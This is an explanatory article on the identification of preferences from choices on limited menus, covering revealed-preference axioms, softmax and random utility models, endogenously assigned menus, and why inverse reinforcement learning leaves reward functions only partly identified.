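# Inferring values from choices on limited sets of options

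## Menus, choices and what it means to identify a value

Inferring values from choices means working out what a person, an organisation or a machine prefers from what it picked and what else it could have picked. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the method for studying consumers in 1938, and economists call it revealed preference. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use versions of it to train machines. A program records how a person drives, or collects people's judgements on pairs of chatbot answers, and fits a numerical score under which those choices make sense. In both fields, the chooser sees only some of the possible options, such as the goods in a shop or two chatbot answers. A choice may therefore reflect what the chooser values, or only how the chooser deals with those particular options, and both can produce the same record of choices.

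### The terms

A menu, also called a choice set, feasible set or opportunity set, is the set of options an agent (anyone or anything that chooses) can choose from on one occasion. The soup, salad and curry on a canteen counter today make a menu. A choice function is a rule for what the agent picks from each possible menu, such as soup when all three dishes are available and salad when the soup has run out. A preference ordering ranks the options from best to worst, say soup over salad over curry. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, assumes that the ordering is strict, with no ties, and derives the choices from it by having the agent pick the highest-ranked option on any menu. Utility is a number for how good each option is for the agent, such as 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for curry. If only the ranking matters, 200, 7 and −3 would work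 just as well.

Many choices come in sequence, and earlier ones change what is possible later. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard model for such cases. An environment consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Together these determine which courses of events an agent can bring about. For a commuter, the states might be home, bus stop and office, the actions cycling and waiting for the bus, and one of the probabilities a one-in-five chance that the bus fails to come. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. This commuter cycles on nine dry mornings out of ten and takes the bus in the rain. A reward function scores states and actions, for instance minus 1 for each minute on the road and minus 20 for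 arriving wet. The model treats the agent as pursuing the discounted sum of these scores, which gives later scores less weight. At a discount rate of 0.9 per step, a score of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. An observer who can watch the policy, and perhaps knows the environment, has to infer the reward function, and often more than one fits.

Other terms describe choices that do not fit a single ranking. Contraction consistency is the condition that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu containing it. A diner who chooses soup from soup, salad and curry should still choose soup when the curry is gone. If she switches to salad, her choices show menu dependence, which means that adding or removing an option changes how she ranks or chooses between two others. A context effect is any shift in choice that the menu, the wording or the order causes while the options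 themselves stay the same, as when more diners choose whatever is listed first. An agent's consideration set is the part of the menu that the agent notices and evaluates. If a diner never sees the curry, her consideration set is only soup and salad, even if the cook assumes she considered all three.

### Softmax choice

People do not always pick the same thing from the same menu. The usual way to allow for this is softmax choice, which also goes by the names Boltzmann and logit choice. It makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility:

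$$P(a \mid M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,u(a))}{\sum_{b \in M} \exp(\beta\,u(b))}$$

Here $M$ is the menu, $u$ is the utility, and $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow utility. If soup, salad and curry have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the diner chooses soup 66.5 per cent of the time, salad 24.5 per cent and curry 9 per cent. She picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and chooses soup more than 99 per cent of the time when $\beta = 5$.

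Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential using an argument whose core goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the gap between their utilities, whatever else is on the menu. The soup-to-salad ratio times the salad-to-curry ratio must equal the soup-to-curry ratio, while the corresponding utility gaps add. So the function that turns gaps into ratios must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

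That is a strong assumption about menus. If the curry is removed, the diner's probabilities become 73 per cent for soup and 27 per cent for salad, in the same ratio of 2.72 to 1 as before, which seems reasonable. If the curry stays and a second, almost identical soup is added, softmax gives the two soups 80 per cent between them and cuts salad from 24.5 to 14.7 per cent. But the second soup gives someone who had already settled on salad no reason to change her mind. Pitis accepts this limitation, saying that the assumption is compelling when the options are independent but fails when they are similar or redundant.

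Softmax choice between two options is the Bradley-Terry model. Developers use it to fit reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. The condition that other options make no difference holds trivially when a menu has only two options. So no number of pairwise comparisons can show whether adding a third answer would have changed the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the first two.

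The menu also determines what a choice is evidence of. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply the formula to many kinds of human behaviour, including some that do not look like choices from a list. For example, they treat switching a robot off as a choice between "off" and "do nothing", and conclude that the person preferred the robot stopping to whatever it was about to do. The observer has to supply this set of options, which appears in the formula's denominator, and a different set would have led to a different conclusion from the same button press.

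### Too few observations, or the wrong kind

An observer can estimate only roughly how often the diner takes soup after six lunches, but very accurately after 6,000. This is an estimation problem, so observing more lunches solves it.

Suppose the observer also wants to know her utilities and her $\beta$. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$ give exactly the same probabilities as utilities of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta = 0.5$. She may care mildly and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly, and no number of observed lunches would show which. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind, with stated assumptions, would single out one answer.

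Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the observer already knows the full probability distribution from which the observations come, which no finite sample can provide. Whatever the observer still cannot work out is an identification problem, and collecting more of the same data does not help with it. Better data or further assumptions can help, although Manski warns that conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

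In partial identification, the data narrow the possible answers without singling one out. Manski explains this with missing answers in a survey. In an invented example, 80 per cent of people reply to a yes-or-no question and 60 per cent of those say yes, so the known yeses are 48 per cent of everyone. The 20 per cent who did not reply might all have said yes or all have said no, so the true share lies between 48 and 68 per cent. A survey a hundred times larger with the same percentages would leave the interval just as wide. Choices from menus that an agent never faced are missing in much the same way, and an observer can fill them in only by assumption.

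### What one choice leaves open

Three options $a$, $b$ and $c$ have six possible strict orderings: $abc$, $acb$, $bac$, $bca$, $cab$ and $cba$. If an agent chooses $a$ from $\{a, b, c\}$, only $abc$ and $acb$ remain, since they are the two that rank $a$ first. The choice does not show whether the agent prefers $b$ to $c$. Repeating the same menu does not narrow the orderings further, because the agent will choose $a$ every time.

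Choices from $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ determine which of the six orderings the agent has. Kumar shows that the observer needs all three pairs. For example, only the menu $\{b, c\}$ separates $abc$ from $acb$, because every other menu with more than one option contains $a$, which the agent would choose under either ordering.

Ten options have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible strict orderings. A single choice from all ten leaves $9! = 362{,}880$ of them, since the other nine options can be in any order. A full record, with one choice from every menu of two or more options, would cover $2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$ menus.

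An observer who is sure that the agent has a strict ordering can look at choices from only the 45 pairs and deduce the choices from the other 968 menus. If the agent has no such ordering, those deductions may be wrong. Three options allow 24 different choice functions (two possible picks from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and only six of them come from a strict ordering. An observer who has collected only choices from pairs is assuming, without checking, that choices from the larger menus agree with them.

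The amount of data needed also depends on the question. Kumar considers a survey about products in which buying nothing is one of the options. A single menu with every option on it is enough to find a customer's favourite product, if she would buy any. To find which products she would accept, the survey has to pair each product with buying nothing. For nine products, that makes one menu for the favourite, nine for the acceptable set and 45 for the complete ranking. Someone who only wants to know the favourite doesn't need the rest of the ranking. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about reward functions, that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use.

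### Three things "the agent's values" can mean

Writers who infer "values" from choices use the word in at least three senses. It can mean whatever reproduces the choices already recorded, whatever predicts choices on new menus, or what the agent would endorse on reflection.

A nurse on night shifts uses a vending machine that sells crisps, chocolate bars and bruised apples. She buys the chocolate on sixty nights out of sixty. An observer concludes that she values sweetness, and the rule "she takes the sweetest thing" fits every purchase. Then the hospital opens a night canteen with soup, sandwiches and the same chocolate bars. The rule predicts chocolate, but she takes the soup. She wanted the most filling thing available, which in the machine was also the sweetest. One night at the canteen distinguished the two rules, which sixty more nights at the machine would not have done, because both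 rules predict chocolate there.

Even if the new rule, "she takes the most filling thing", predicts her purchases everywhere in the hospital, it could still be wrong about what she would endorse, and her purchases would not reveal the error. After seeing her blood-sugar results, she may wish she ate nothing after midnight and regard each of those meals, including the soup, as a lapse.

An observer can test predictions on a held-out menu, one left out when estimating preferences and used afterwards to check them, as the canteen did here by accident. A stable value is an evaluation that keeps its direction across menus and presentations and predicts choices on new ones. There is no such simple test for what an agent would endorse on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes something close to this as informed preferences, the ones a person would have if rational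 and informed. The essay points out that to identify them, an observer must correct the observed preferences using a standard from outside the data. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to want less. If so, narrow menus can shape what people want as well as the evidence about it, and asking people to reflect would not necessarily undo that.

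Disputes about AI training often depend on what people mean by "identifying a value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers who train language models on human comparisons have replaced values with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human preferences are partly constructed and vary with context, so a reward function fitted to them may not represent what people value at all. Both objections could hold even if a reward model predicts quite well which of two answers people will pick.

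### Four positions

The revealed-preference tradition holds that choices reveal preferences if the menus vary enough and the choices pass certain consistency tests. Some writers reply that the menu can be part of what a person values, so someone whose choices shift with the options need not be confused or inconsistent. Others treat the shifts as disturbances on top of stable preferences, and hold that a good enough model of the disturbances could remove them. Sceptics hold that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, citing Sen (1973) and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), accepts that reliable inference may be impossible without controversial assumptions about human rationality. These positions disagree about whether the observer knows which options the agent had and which it noticed, whether a shift with the menu expresses a value,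 a disturbance or an error, and what evidence, if any, could decide between these. For language models, there is a prior disagreement about whether they choose consistently enough across menus to have preferences worth recovering.

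## The case that choices reveal preferences when menus vary enough

Between 1938 and 1971, economists studying revealed preference worked out how much menus must vary, and in what ways choices must be consistent, for only one preference ordering to fit the choices.

### Checking a shopper's purchases

Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer that did not rely on utility, which nobody can observe. As Bossert and Suzumura recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009), he started from prices, a budget and the basket of goods the consumer bought. Her menu is every basket she could afford. If she bought basket $x$ when she could have afforded basket $y$, she has revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the condition that she never also reveals a preference for $y$ over $x$.

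Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week. In the first week a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8, so she chose each basket over the other. That violates the weak axiom, and no strict ranking of baskets accounts for both purchases.

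Suppose instead that she had bought 4 loaves and 3 cheeses in the first week, and 3 loaves and 4 cheeses in the second. Each basket would have cost £11 in the other week. These purchases satisfy the weak axiom, but only because she couldn't afford either basket in the week she bought the other, so the observer still doesn't know which she prefers.

The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it can miss a cycle in which a shopper reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Bossert and Suzumura cite a 1958 proof that the axiom rules out such cycles when there are only two goods, and a 1960 demonstration that it doesn't when there are more. Hendrik Houthakker had already proposed a stronger condition in 1950, the strong axiom, which requires that no chain of revealed preferences, however long, leads back to its starting point.

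Bossert and Suzumura give a standard argument for why a sensible agent would avoid circles, in a version taken from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Mr Jones prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. He owns A, and an estate agent offers him C for a small premium, then B for another, then A for a third. If each swap costs £100, he ends up with the property he started with and £300 less. This is a reason to avoid circles, but the observer still has to check whether a given shopper does.

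Real records contain a finite number of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved what such a record can establish. If the purchases pass a version of the strong axiom that allows for ties, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function accounts for all of them. The test is whether there are utility levels $u_i$ and positive weights $\lambda_i$ such that, for every two purchases $i$ and $j$,

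$$u_i \le u_j + \lambda_j\, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

The product $p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$ is how much more basket $i$ would have cost than basket $j$ at week $j$'s prices. For the inconsistent shopper it is −£2 both ways, so $u_1$ would have to be both lower and higher than $u_2$. For the consistent shopper it is +£1 both ways, and the inequalities have solutions with $u_1$ above, below or equal to $u_2$. Passing Afriat's test therefore guarantees that some preference fits the record, but several different preferences may fit it.

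### One ordering from choices on every menu

In 1959 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that the theory becomes much simpler if the choice function covers every finite menu, including menus of exactly two or three baskets, which shops do not offer. Suppose an agent picks one option from each menu drawn from a finite set. Contraction consistency requires her to keep that pick when other options are removed. On this domain, contraction consistency is equivalent to the weak axiom. If she picked $x$ over $y$ on one menu and $y$ over $x$ on another, contraction consistency would require her to pick both from the pair $\{x, y\}$, but she can pick only one.

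The ordering then follows in four steps.

1. Write $x \succ y$ if the agent picks $x$ from $\{x, y\}$. She picks something from every pair, so this ranks every pair.
2. Suppose $x \succ y$ and $y \succ z$, and consider $\{x, y, z\}$. If she picked $y$ there, she would also have to pick $y$ from $\{x, y\}$, where she in fact picks $x$. If she picked $z$, she would have to pick $z$ from $\{y, z\}$, where she picks $y$. So she picks $x$, and by contraction consistency she also picks $x$ from $\{x, z\}$. Hence $x \succ z$, and there are no circles.
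3. If she picks $x$ from a larger menu, she also picks $x$ from every pair made of $x$ and another option on that menu. Her pick is therefore always the highest-ranked option available.
4. Any other strict ordering would reverse at least one pair, and her choice from that pair contradicts it.

The proof derives the ordering from choices on pairs and triples alone, and uses larger menus only to confirm that choices there follow the same ordering. Ten options form 45 pairs and 120 triples. With the triples, the observer can check that the agent has an ordering instead of assuming it.

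Suppose a diner picks soup over salad, salad over curry and curry over soup. A record of only these three choices satisfies the weak axiom, because no two dishes appear together more than once. If the canteen then offers all three, any choice she makes will violate the axiom, because she has already rejected each dish for one of the others. The economist Amartya Sen proved the general result in 1971. The weak and strong axioms are equivalent if the choice function covers all menus of up to three options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains. Social scientists rarely have such complete records, so they have to rely on the strong axiom to derive a transitive preference.

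Sen also allowed for ties, where an agent finds several options on a menu equally acceptable. Contraction consistency is then too weak by itself. A diner might accept either soup or salad when those are the only dishes, but accept only soup once curry is added. This satisfies contraction consistency, even though adding curry has broken the tie between soup and salad. A second condition excludes such cases by requiring that, if two options are both acceptable on a menu, adding more options never makes only one of them unacceptable. Together the two conditions are equivalent to the weak axiom.

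In 1966 Marcel Richter gave a condition, similar to Houthakker's, that applies to any collection of menus. Choices satisfy it if and only if some ordering accounts for them. Whether that ordering is unique depends on which menus are in the collection. An agent who picks $a$ from $\{a, b\}$ and $c$ from $\{c, d\}$ satisfies the condition, but 6 of the 24 strict orderings of the four options fit her choices.

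### Luce's axiom and the two buses

All of this assumes that the agent picks the same thing every time. Softmax choice drops that assumption. To find the odds between options $a$ and $b$ on a menu $M$, divide one softmax probability by the other:

$$\frac{P(a \mid M)}{P(b \mid M)} = \frac{\exp(\beta u(a))}{\exp(\beta u(b))} = \exp\big(\beta\,[u(a) - u(b)]\big)$$

Both probabilities have the same denominator, the sum over the whole menu, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The odds between two options are therefore the same on every menu that contains both. This condition is Luce's axiom, which economists also call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

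The derivation also works in reverse. Suppose the axiom holds and every option on a menu has some chance of being chosen. Pick a reference option $r$, and let $v(x)$ be the odds of $x$ against $r$ when they are the only two options, with $v(r) = 1$. Then the probability of $x$ on any menu is $v(x)$ divided by the sum of $v$ over that menu, which is softmax with $\beta u = \ln v$. For ten options, the observer can measure the odds on nine pairs and calculate the probabilities on all 1,013 menus of two or more options, though most of that information comes from the axiom rather than the measurements.

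The best-known objection to Luce's axiom involves two buses, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) credits it to Gérard Debreu in 1960. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between car and red bus must stay at 1 to 1. If commuters don't care about colour, the odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1, so the share who drive falls from 50 to 33.3 per cent. But one would expect 50 per cent to keep driving and 25 per cent to take each bus, which makes the odds between car and red bus 2 to 1.

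Before the blue bus arrives, an observer who uses softmax with $\beta = 1$ infers that commuters value the car and the red bus equally. Afterwards, the same calculation gives the car an advantage of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, over the red bus, even though the commuters' opinion of cars has not changed.

A defender of stable preferences can give up Luce's axiom. Suppose each commuter's utility for an option has a random part that varies from person to person and day to day. One standard assumption about these random parts, which makes them independent across options, gives softmax. But someone who doesn't want to take a bus this morning will want neither the red one nor the blue one, so the two buses' utilities should rise and fall together. The nested logit model allows for this, and *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) credits it to Ben-Akiva (1973) and McFadden (1978). The observer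 puts similar options in one group, or nest, with a parameter $\lambda$ that is 1 when their random parts are independent and approaches 0 as they become almost the same. When the car and the two buses are equally good on average, the share who drive is $1/(1 + 2^{\lambda})$.

| Share of commuters (per cent) | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50 | 50 | – |
| After, with Luce's axiom ($\lambda = 1$) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
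| After, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 41.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| After, with $\lambda$ close to 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The observer needs more than one menu to estimate $\lambda$. Shares of 41.4, 29.3 and 29.3 per cent fit a nested logit with $\lambda = 0.5$ and equal average utilities, but they fit plain softmax just as well if commuters value the car 0.35 more than either bus. Withdrawing the blue bus lets the observer tell the two models apart, because 50 per cent of commuters should then drive under the nested logit and 58.6 per cent under softmax. Varying the menu helps here, as the revealed-preference position implies, although the observer still had to decide that the buses belonged in the same nest.

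### Different populations, identical choices

Softmax and the nested logit are special cases of the random utility model, which Block and Marschak set out around 1960. The model describes a population by the share of people who hold each strict ordering of the options. Each person picks the option they rank highest on the menu they face. The model can also describe one person whose ordering varies from day to day.

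The model is testable. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) gives a short proof that a condition due to McFadden and Richter is necessary and sufficient for choice probabilities to come from some such population. For any list of choices from menus, the sum of their probabilities must not exceed the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ordering. Suppose 70 per cent of people pick $a$ from $\{a, b\}$, 70 per cent pick $b$ from $\{b, c\}$ and 70 per cent pick $c$ from $\{a, c\}$. At most two of these choices are consistent with any one ordering, but the probabilities add up to 2.1, so no population of people with strict orderings could have produced them. With 60 per cent each, the total is 1.8, which is allowed.

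With three or fewer options, complete choice probabilities determine the share of people who hold each ordering. With four they may not, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. In one population, half the people rank the options $abcd$ and half rank them $badc$. In another, half have $abdc$ and half $bacd$. Four options make eleven menus of two or more:

- On the four menus containing both $a$ and $b$, half of each population picks $a$ and half picks $b$.
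- On the six menus containing only one of $a$ and $b$, everyone picks that one.
- On $\{c, d\}$, half picks $c$ and half picks $d$.

The two populations have no ordering in common, yet their choice probabilities are the same on every menu. The people who prefer $a$ to $b$ are the ones who prefer $c$ to $d$ in the first population and the ones who prefer $d$ to $c$ in the second. Choice probabilities don't show this difference because they give only the share of people who pick each option from each menu, and don't link a person's choice on $\{a, b\}$ to the same person's choice on $\{c, d\}$.

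In *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, Caradonna and Turansick (2026) give these four orderings to voters choosing between rail expansion, buses, congestion charges and bike lanes. Suburban commuters, who rank rail first and congestion charges last, make up three-eighths of the electorate in this example. Even straw polls on every possible menu of policies would show only that the suburban share is between a quarter and five-eighths. They also prove that whenever two populations make the same choices on every menu, one can be turned into the other by a finite series of exchanges like the one in Fishburn's example, which swaps the pair $abcd$ and $badc$ for the pair $abdc$ and $bacd$.

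The ambiguity is a problem for estimating how many voters would get both things they wanted, or how many people a policy would hurt. It does not affect predictions of how many people will pick each option from a menu.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity in two main ways. One is to follow the same people across menus. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) find that varying people's budgets only partially identifies the distribution of preferences, and that panel data, which track individuals over time, are one way to identify it fully. The other is to rule out some orderings in advance. For choices between gambles, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 2006 result by Gul and Pesendorfer that the distribution is unique if everyone ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. But Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the fraction of orderings a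 model can allow while remaining identified falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

The ambiguity remains under softmax. Softmax gives every ordering some probability, so with four or more options, some of that probability can always be moved between orderings without changing the choice probabilities. Turansick concludes that choice probabilities satisfying Luce's axiom never determine a unique population in this case. An observer who assumes softmax gets a single set of scaled utility differences, but populations that softmax does not describe would have produced the same data.

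### When tastes decide who sees which menu

Every comparison across menus so far has assumed that people facing different menus have the same mix of tastes. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, calls this assumption a hidden randomised trial and points out that shops, insurance brokers and online platforms often choose menus to suit the customer. Wang works out what can still be inferred when they do.

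In Wang's example a delivery platform lists two restaurants, Aki for sushi and Bella Napoli for pizza. Half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. A third restaurant joins, an expensive sushi place called Chiyo from which nobody orders. The platform shows Chiyo to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers and 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. With 1,000 users, the orders look like this:

| Restaurants shown | Users | Order from Aki | Order from Bella Napoli | Aki's share |
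|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.1 |
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.9 |

Aki's share is nine times as high when Chiyo is on the list, but Chiyo changed nobody's order. If everyone had seen the same list, Aki's share would have been 0.5 whether or not the list included Chiyo. An analyst might wrongly conclude that Chiyo, an overpriced sushi restaurant, works as a decoy that makes Aki, an ordinary one, look like good value.

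The analyst can get much closer to the truth by also using the number of people who saw each menu. The 450 people who chose Aki from all three restaurants and the 50 who chose it from two must all prefer it to Bella Napoli. By the same reasoning, the other 500 prefer Bella Napoli, so Aki's share would be exactly 0.5 if everyone saw the two-restaurant list. If everyone saw the three-restaurant list, the 450 who chose Aki from it would still do so, but the 50 who chose Aki from the shorter list might prefer Chiyo. Aki's share would therefore be between 0.45 and 0.5.

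The raw rates would not have been enough. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 users had seen the longer list and 9 of them had chosen Aki, while 99 of the other 990 had chosen it from the shorter list. The rates would still be 0.9 and 0.1, but only 108 of the 1,000 users would prefer Aki to Bella Napoli. If all 1,000 had seen the longer list, Aki's share would be between 0.009 and 0.108.

These bounds require no assumption about how the platform assigns menus, but they do require that the analyst sees every menu and its frequency. They also require that every user has a strict ranking of the options, notices everything on the menu, and picks the option they rank highest. This assumption about users rules out a decoy effect, because adding an option can't lead more people to choose another one when everyone chooses from a fixed ranking. So Wang's calculation shows that the orders are not evidence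 of a decoy effect, but it could not have detected one.

The paper also proves that, if menus may depend on tastes in any way, every possible dataset fits some population with strict orderings. The proof gives each person an ordering that ranks their pick first, and supposes that the platform showed each menu only to people whose orderings produce the choices observed from it. This considerably weakens the revealed-preference position, whose main attraction was that an observer could test whether choices come from stable orderings. When different people face different menus, that test works only if tastes did not determine who saw which menu.

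To get exact answers instead of bounds for menus like the longer list, Wang adds assumptions and more data. The analyst needs several markets with different mixes of tastes, at least as many as there are options on the menu. The platform must use the same rule in all of them. The chance that a user sees a menu must be above zero and depend only on what that user would pick from it. Take the two-restaurant list, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the chances of seeing it for people who would pick Aki and Bella Napoli from it. In the first market, 5 per cent of all users see this list and order from Aki, and 45 per cent see it and order from Bella Napoli. In a second market the figures are 6 and 36 per cent. Dividing each figure by the matching chance gives the share of all users who would pick that restaurant, and the two shares must add up to 1:

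$$\frac{0.05}{g_a} + \frac{0.45}{g_b} = 1, \qquad \frac{0.06}{g_a} + \frac{0.36}{g_b} = 1$$

The only solution is $g_a = 0.1$ and $g_b = 0.9$, so 60 per cent of users in the second market would choose Aki. If the calculation produced a chance above 1 or below 0, the analyst would know that at least one assumption was false, but not which one. Wang notes that the common rule fails if the platform deliberately tries different rules in different markets.

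### What a single fixed menu leaves open

Defenders of revealed preference can concede that when an agent only ever faces one menu, a perfect fit is no evidence that a model is right. If the agent always picks the same option, its choices can't violate the weak or strong axiom, because a violation requires at least two menus. Softmax can fit any set of positive choice shares, since an observer can set each option's scaled utility to the logarithm of its share.

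The observer does learn how often each option comes first. Suppose a canteen offers the same three dishes every day, and 50 per cent of customers take soup, 30 per cent salad and 20 per cent curry. If the soup ran out, the salad's share could be anything from 30 per cent, if all the soup eaters chose curry, to 80 per cent, if they all chose salad. Softmax gives 60 per cent, but nothing in the record supports that figure over the others. To find out, the canteen would have to leave soup off the counter on some days, and choose those days without regard to who was coming to lunch.

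## Why one environment leaves the reward function open

When each of an agent's choices affects what it can do next, the environment takes the place of the menu, because it determines which courses of events the agent can bring about. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior in an environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000. Economists had been fitting similar models since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

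Someone who only wants to copy an agent in the environment where they watched it needs its policy, not its reward function. The reward function matters for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The tax has varied little, so past data can't directly show how Danes would respond to a much lower one. Economists therefore used choices made under the high tax to estimate what car owners want, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. A reward function that fits the observed choices may still give wrong predictions for other taxes.

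### A constant reward fits everything

If an agent's reward is the same in every state, whatever it does, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. Even if we assume that an agent always acts optimally, observing its behavior can't rule out a constant reward.

Ng and Russell also described the other rewards that fit. If the reward $R$ depends only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

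$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities for following the policy, and $P_a$ is the table for taking action $a$ in every state. The identity matrix is $I$, and the discount factor is $\gamma$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the discounted total reward from each state onwards under the policy, so the condition requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. Setting $R$ to zero always satisfies the condition, and doubling any nonzero solution gives another solution.

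Rewards that differ in more interesting ways can also fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid of squares that always takes a shortest path to square $x$. The agent may value only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at square $y$ and pass through $y$ whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. Both explanations imply the same path from every starting square, so watching more journeys through this maze doesn't help, but moving the walls does. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding. In another, the agent settles for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which lets the observer compare the two rewards.

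### One free number for every state

An optimal agent shows only which action is best in each state. An agent that follows softmax choice shows more, because the frequencies of its actions indicate how much better one is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much more. Their agent maximises its discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Its best policy is then

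$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

This is the softmax formula with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $f(s,a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ is $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and $v(s')$ is the most the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards, counting both reward and entropy. The agent therefore compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states they lead to.

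The denominator equals $\exp(v(s)/\lambda)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

If the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the only unknown on the right is $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any numbers the observer chooses for $v$, there is exactly one reward function under which the agent would behave as it did and the states would have those values. Substituting the formula for $f$ into $Q$ gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Summing $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ over the actions then gives $\exp(v(s)/\lambda)$, because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value of a state, and when $\gamma$ is below 1 that equation has only one solution.

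Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value for each state.

The terms containing $v$ are an example of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It changes the rewards along the way without changing which course of events is best. If the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

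$$[v(s_0) - \gamma v(s_1)] + \gamma[v(s_1) - \gamma v(s_2)] + \gamma^2[v(s_2) - \gamma v(s_3)] + \dots = v(s_0)$$

Everything after the first term cancels. The total depends only on where the agent starts, which it can't influence.

### Worthless or fairly priced

Take an agent with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". In state 1 she holds a certificate, and in state 2 she doesn't. Once a year she either stays as she is or switches, which means selling the certificate if she has it and buying it if she doesn't. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose she picks each action half the time in both states. Two choices of $v$ give these rewards:

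| Values assumed | State 1, stay | State 1, switch | State 2, stay | State 2, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v = (0, 0)$ | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| $v = (10, 0)$ | 0.31 | 9.31 | −0.69 | −9.69 |

For example, switching in state 1 with $v = (10, 0)$ gives $\log 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0 + 10 = 9.31$.

In the first row, the certificate is worthless to her. In the second row, she gets 1 more each year that she starts with the certificate, another 9 when she sells it, and 9 less when she buys it. The price of 9 is fair because a certificate bought today brings 1 next year and can then be sold for 9, and that total of 10 is worth 9 today at a discount factor of 0.9. She trades at random either because she doesn't care about the certificate or because she values it at exactly its price. An observer can't tell which from her trades, however many they see.

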